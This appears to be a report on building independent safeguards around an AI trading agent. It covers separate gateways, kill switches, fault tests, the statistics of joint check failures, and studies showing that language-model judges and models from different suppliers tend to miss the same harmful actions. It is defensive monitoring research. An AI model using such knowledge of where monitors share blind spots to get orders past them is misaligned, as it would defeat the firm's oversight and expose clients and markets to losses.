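The firm also has to ask where each entry comes from, because two data services may resell the same exchange's prices, and two AI products may run on the same model.

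Counting shared entries doesn't tell the fund which to remove first. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance c that a common cause defeats two barriers from the chances a and b that each fails for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × a × b

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of bad orders independently, and a server fault disables both for another 0.1%. About 11 in every 10,000 bad orders then get past both checks, 10 of them because of the server. Adding a third check on the same server would lower the total only to about 10. Moving one of the first two checks to another server, even one that fails just as often, would lower it to just over 1. The fund should therefore start with whatever fails most often and disables the most checks, which here means the feed and the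 server.

### Removing the worst dependences

The fund can buy prices from a second service, Feed 2, and block orders when the two feeds differ by more than, say, 1%. If Feed 1 freezes at $40 while the share falls to $25, the difference reveals the fault. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, also recommends checking how long ago each price arrived and whether it is far from the recent average.

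The price collar and position limit should run on a gateway with its own server. Many of the trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review had this arrangement, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The gateway should use fixed rules and no AI. One rule could be a volume limit like the one Citigroup added in 2022, which does not need a price.

Good evidence supports combining fixed rules with a language model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, mostly in computing tasks such as managing databases. A set of fixed rules and one language-model judge failed almost independently, while any two language-model judges tended to miss the same harmful actions. The rules did much worse on a type of action they weren't written for, and no attacker was trying to get past them, so a firm shouldn't assume the same result for its own orders.

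Wang and Saxena found that none of the published trading-agent code they examined enforced a position limit outside the language model.

The gateway can count what the agent has traded using a "drop copy", a report of a firm's trades that the exchange produces as they happen. If the agent's log shows 2,000 shares bought and the drop copy shows 20,000, the gateway should stop the agent. FIA recommends this comparison, though it notes that the contents and delivery of drop copies vary between exchanges.

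The kill switch should be at the broker, with the fund's risk officer able to trigger it over a separate connection. FIA says a trader should not be able to override a broker's kill switch. After Knight Capital's loss, Michael Chin argued that monitoring "must sit outside the trading architecture" so that one failure could not disable both (Flanagan, 2012, *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight*). Chin's company sold a kill switch of this kind, but Knight's slow risk monitor supports his point.

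A separate connection can still share a network. FIA warns that a major network failure at a firm may also disable its other ways of cancelling orders. The exchange may then be the only one able to cancel the firm's open orders automatically, through a service that does so when the firm's connection drops.

FIA also suggests that a kill switch may be redundant if the trader, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That could be true if those controls never failed for the same reason. A firm that has not tested for shared failures should keep the kill switch.

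The AI reviewer should work from original sources instead of the agent's summary, and the loss alert should send the supervisor the figures without Model A's explanation.

Some dependencies will remain. The two gateway limits share a server, and the same risk officer may control the limits, the alert and the kill switch. A small fund may have to accept this, but it should at least arrange for the broker to act if the officer cannot.

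### What failing closed requires

Each check on the gateway should fail closed, blocking orders when a price is missing, too old or impossible. Checking only for missing data is not enough, because a frozen price or a value like Citigroup's −1 can be mistaken for a valid price. FIA applies the same principle to limits, saying that the system should refuse orders in any product for which nobody has set a maximum order size.

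An alert cannot block an order, so it should notify a supervisor when its data is missing. Otherwise the supervisor can't tell a day without problems from a broken alert, as happened at Citigroup in 2021.

### Breaking things on purpose

A fault test shows whether the new design works. The fund copies its system, replays a past trading day and adds orders it knows are bad. It then introduces one fault at a time and records which checks fail. The table gives results the invented fund might get.

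| Fault | Checks that fail in the first design | Checks that fail after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Feed 1 | Reviewer, collar, position limit, loss alert | Reviewer |
| Freeze Feed 1 at $40 while the share falls to $25 | Reviewer, collar, loss alert | Reviewer |
| Corrupt Model A's summary of the news and alerts | Reviewer, loss alert | None |
| Send 100 times the usual number of trade reports | All five, because the server falls behind | Loss alert |

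In live trading, an order usually goes no further once one check blocks it, so nobody learns whether the other checks would have caught it. In a fault test, every check should run on every order, even after another has blocked it. The fund should record referrals to a person separately from blocks, because a referral catches nothing if the supervisor is absent. In Yang's study, several conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches.

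The test should include people as well as software. The fund could run it on a day when a covering colleague is on duty and see how long the kill switch takes. Firms that buy trading algorithms also need their own test. The buyers in the FCA's review relied on the vendor's simulations, but a vendor cannot easily test how its product behaves with a particular firm's feeds and staff.

A change of AI model can invalidate earlier test results. During part of Yang's experiment, the supplier ran a different version from the one requested, and often the only sign was the version name recorded with each answer. A firm should record that name and repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

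Checks need to be tested together as well as separately. When Yang improved a set of rules, the rules missed fewer harmful actions, but the language-model judges already caught nearly all of the additional actions the rules now caught, so the improvement added little or no protection overall. A firm deciding which check to buy should count the bad orders that each candidate catches and its existing checks miss.

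### Why 30,000 clean trials are needed

Showing that two checks rarely fail together takes far more evidence than proving that they depend on the same feed, which a single fault test can do.

Suppose two checks really do miss the same bad order at a rate p. The chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the firm needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

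n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, a firm needs to test about 30,000 bad orders without a joint miss. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same "3 divided by n" rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. By this rule, 300 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the firm sees one joint miss, it needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

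The trials must also be independent. Suppose the firm simulates 300 feed outages and sends 100 bad orders during each, for 30,000 in all. Orders in the same outage tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, each batch of 100 counts as only about two independent trials. The firm then has about 600 independent trials and can claim a rate below roughly 1 in 200.

Live trading would take too long to provide the evidence. A firm that sees 20 bad orders a day would need about six years to collect 30,000, and by then it would probably have changed its software and AI models many times. Simulation is faster but, again, limited to the errors its testers think of. To claim that two checks fail together less than once in 10,000 bad orders, most firms will therefore have to rely on how the checks work as well as on test results.

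### Does a second AI supplier help?

The fund could also run its AI reviewer on a model from another company. But Ross and colleagues found that a shared provider did not predict correlated trading, which is one argument against relying on a change of provider.

Two other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was meant to complement. The two models with the most similar errors came from different families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The setup whose errors differed most from a single judge's improved on that judge by 10 points, while the setup with the most similar errors improved on it by 3. The experiment had six setups and two judges, so this pattern is only suggestive.

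In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The case for a second supplier is stronger when the danger is that one company's model fails. Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* simulates AI agents that manage money for many clients. In one test, Kohli made the agents too pessimistic about shares for five days. When this affected only the largest provider, with 80% of the agents, share prices fell by up to 1.05%. When it affected only one of ten equal providers, prices fell by up to 0.19%. But when every provider's agents made the same mistake, prices fell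 by over 1.2%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

This largely reconciles the two sides. A second supplier protects against an outage, a bad update or a compromised model at the first, but much less against a misreading that most models share. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' own mathematics, in which mixing model families removes the reactions particular to each family and leaves those common to all.

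A company's name is also a poor guide to how a model works. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on the larger of two public leaderboards, slightly more than sharing a company did. When they had 20 models rate job applicants, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

A firm can instead choose models by measuring how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures this by compressing pairs of answers with software like that used for zip files. If two models' answers compress better together than apart, they have patterns in common. Across 38 models, groups of five chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. The method doesn't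 require knowing the correct answers. However, the tests used standard exam questions, not trades, so the fund would still have to test any new reviewer on its own orders.

### Changes tested against synchronized selling

The changes described so far protect a single fund. Kohli also simulated ways to stop many clients' agents from selling at once. In the main tests, the agents held 5% of a market in 20 large US companies, and many followed automatic risk limits. Some sold when volatility rose above a target, and others halved their holdings after a 15% loss.

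The table shows how the changes affected the worst falls the agents caused, meaning the five-day falls that only 1% of periods exceeded. Without them, those falls were roughly 1.4% to 2%, depending on the set of runs. The last column shows the effect on clients' yearly return after trading costs and an allowance for risk.

| Change | Worst falls | Clients' return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
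| Ten AI providers of equal size | No measurable change | +0.03 |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | +0.40 |
| Different risk-limit settings for different clients | 52% smaller | −0.02 |
| A cap on the agents' combined daily trading | 35% smaller | 0.00 |
| Spread trades, different settings and the cap together | 63% smaller | +0.36 |

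Using more providers made no difference because the agents' opinions mostly moved money between shares. The broad selling came from the risk limits, which all responded to the same market. Each limit protected its own client, but together they caused the falls, much as the funds' loss limits probably did in 2007.

The best remedy depended on the kind of limit. When every agent had a volatility target, giving them different settings cut the worst falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut them by only 19%. When every agent sold after a loss, spreading trades cut the falls by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect. According to Kohli, this is because slower trading doesn't change the market volatility that triggers the first kind of limit, but reduces the losses that trigger the second.

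Kohli also replayed real price falls with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with all three remedies in place. They did not deepen the low point of the 2008 crisis, because they sold early and bought back before the market bottomed.

The remedies reduced the worst falls by between 59% and 70% across 14 different sets of assumptions. The benefit to clients was sometimes negative and never clearly different from zero. The agents followed fixed rules and were not real language models, and no other traders tried to profit from predicting their sales. The simulation also moves one day at a time, so it cannot show whether the remedies would help in a crash that lasts minutes, as in May 2010. The 63% reduction is therefore not a forecast, but the remedies are worth testing at firms that manage many accounts.

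### The price of separate checks

Checks that fail separately also tend to raise false alarms separately. Five checks that each wrongly block 1% of sound orders will together block 1% if they always block the same ones, but 4.9% if their mistakes are independent. On a desk with 1,000 orders a day, that is 49 false alarms instead of 10. If each takes five minutes to clear, somebody would spend about four hours a day on them and might soon start approving them without reading.

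A second feed has a similar drawback. If the gateway needs both feeds and each is down 0.1% of the time at different moments, it blocks trading twice as often as it would with one. A third feed would let it continue whenever two agree, but it would add another contract and more software that can fail. An AI reviewer also adds delay. A few seconds hardly matter to a fund that holds shares for weeks, but would make the reviewer unusable for a high-frequency trader.

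Adding a less accurate model can make decisions worse if the firm counts votes. In one of Guneet Kohli's tests, the best judge was right 84% of the time and the panel of nine only 78%. A less accurate checker can still help when either reviewer can stop an order alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 60%. Together they would miss a projected 8% if they fail independently, or about 14% if their failures have a correlation of 0.3. Both figures are below the 20% the person would miss alone.

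Failing closed can cause a loss. Suppose the fund has bought $10 million of shares and the agent is about to sell index futures as a hedge when Feed 1 fails. The gateway blocks the sale, the market drops 3%, and the fund loses about $300,000 that the hedge would have covered.

FIA notes that a kill switch may let through orders that reduce risk while blocking those that increase it. The gateway can do this easily for shares the fund already owns by allowing any sale no larger than the holding in the drop copy. The futures hedge is harder to check because it opens a new position that reduces risk only in combination with the shares. The fund could approve a maximum number of futures contracts in advance and have the risk officer confirm the order by phone. An exception for sales is also dangerous in a crash, because it would let every fund keep selling.

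Safeguards can also conflict. If the kill switch tries to cancel 5,000 orders but the firm's message limit allows 100 messages a second, the last cancellation will go out 50 seconds later. FIA therefore says a message limit should never reject a cancellation. The exchange's automatic cancellation after a lost connection can also remove an order meant to close a risky position, and FIA would leave each firm to decide whether to use it. The firm needs to settle such conflicts in advance and include them in its fault tests.

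### What a firm cannot do alone

A firm can draw up its own table, move its limits to a gateway, buy a second feed and run fault tests. It can also learn from near misses, which the Senior Supervisors Group urged firms to report internally even when the near misses cause no loss. The most useful near miss for this purpose is a bad order that only one check stopped, because one more failure would have let it through.

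Other improvements depend on action by the exchanges. Only they can supply drop copies, which FIA wants in real time and in a consistent format. FIA also wants exchanges to offer a way to view and cancel orders that does not depend on the firm's trading connection. An exchange could also run a fault test with all its members at once to find out how many would stop trading when a shared feed fails.

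AI suppliers could tell customers before changing a model and disclose which underlying model a product uses. But a firm that learns its competitors use the same model may still have little reason to switch. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm gains from using the most capable model, even if more variety would make the market safer.

Regulators or an industry body would have to collect data on joint failures. If 50 firms each saw 20 bad orders a day, together they would record 30,000 in 30 trading days, which would take one firm six years. For each bad order, a firm could report which checks it ran, which of them missed the order and what those had in common, without revealing its strategy. The pooled rate of joint failure would describe an average firm, so a firm with unusual checks would still need its own tests. The firms would also have to agree on what counts as a bad order.

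Kohli's cap on trading needs shared data too, because no single platform can see how much all the agents are selling. In the proposed system, each platform reports only a total for its clients, and the combined figure includes random noise to hide what any one client did. With 10 million clients, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on about 23% more of the trading days. A similar system might work for counts of joint failures, which are also totals, but firms have far fewer bad orders than clients, so the noise could easily hide the rare cases that matter.
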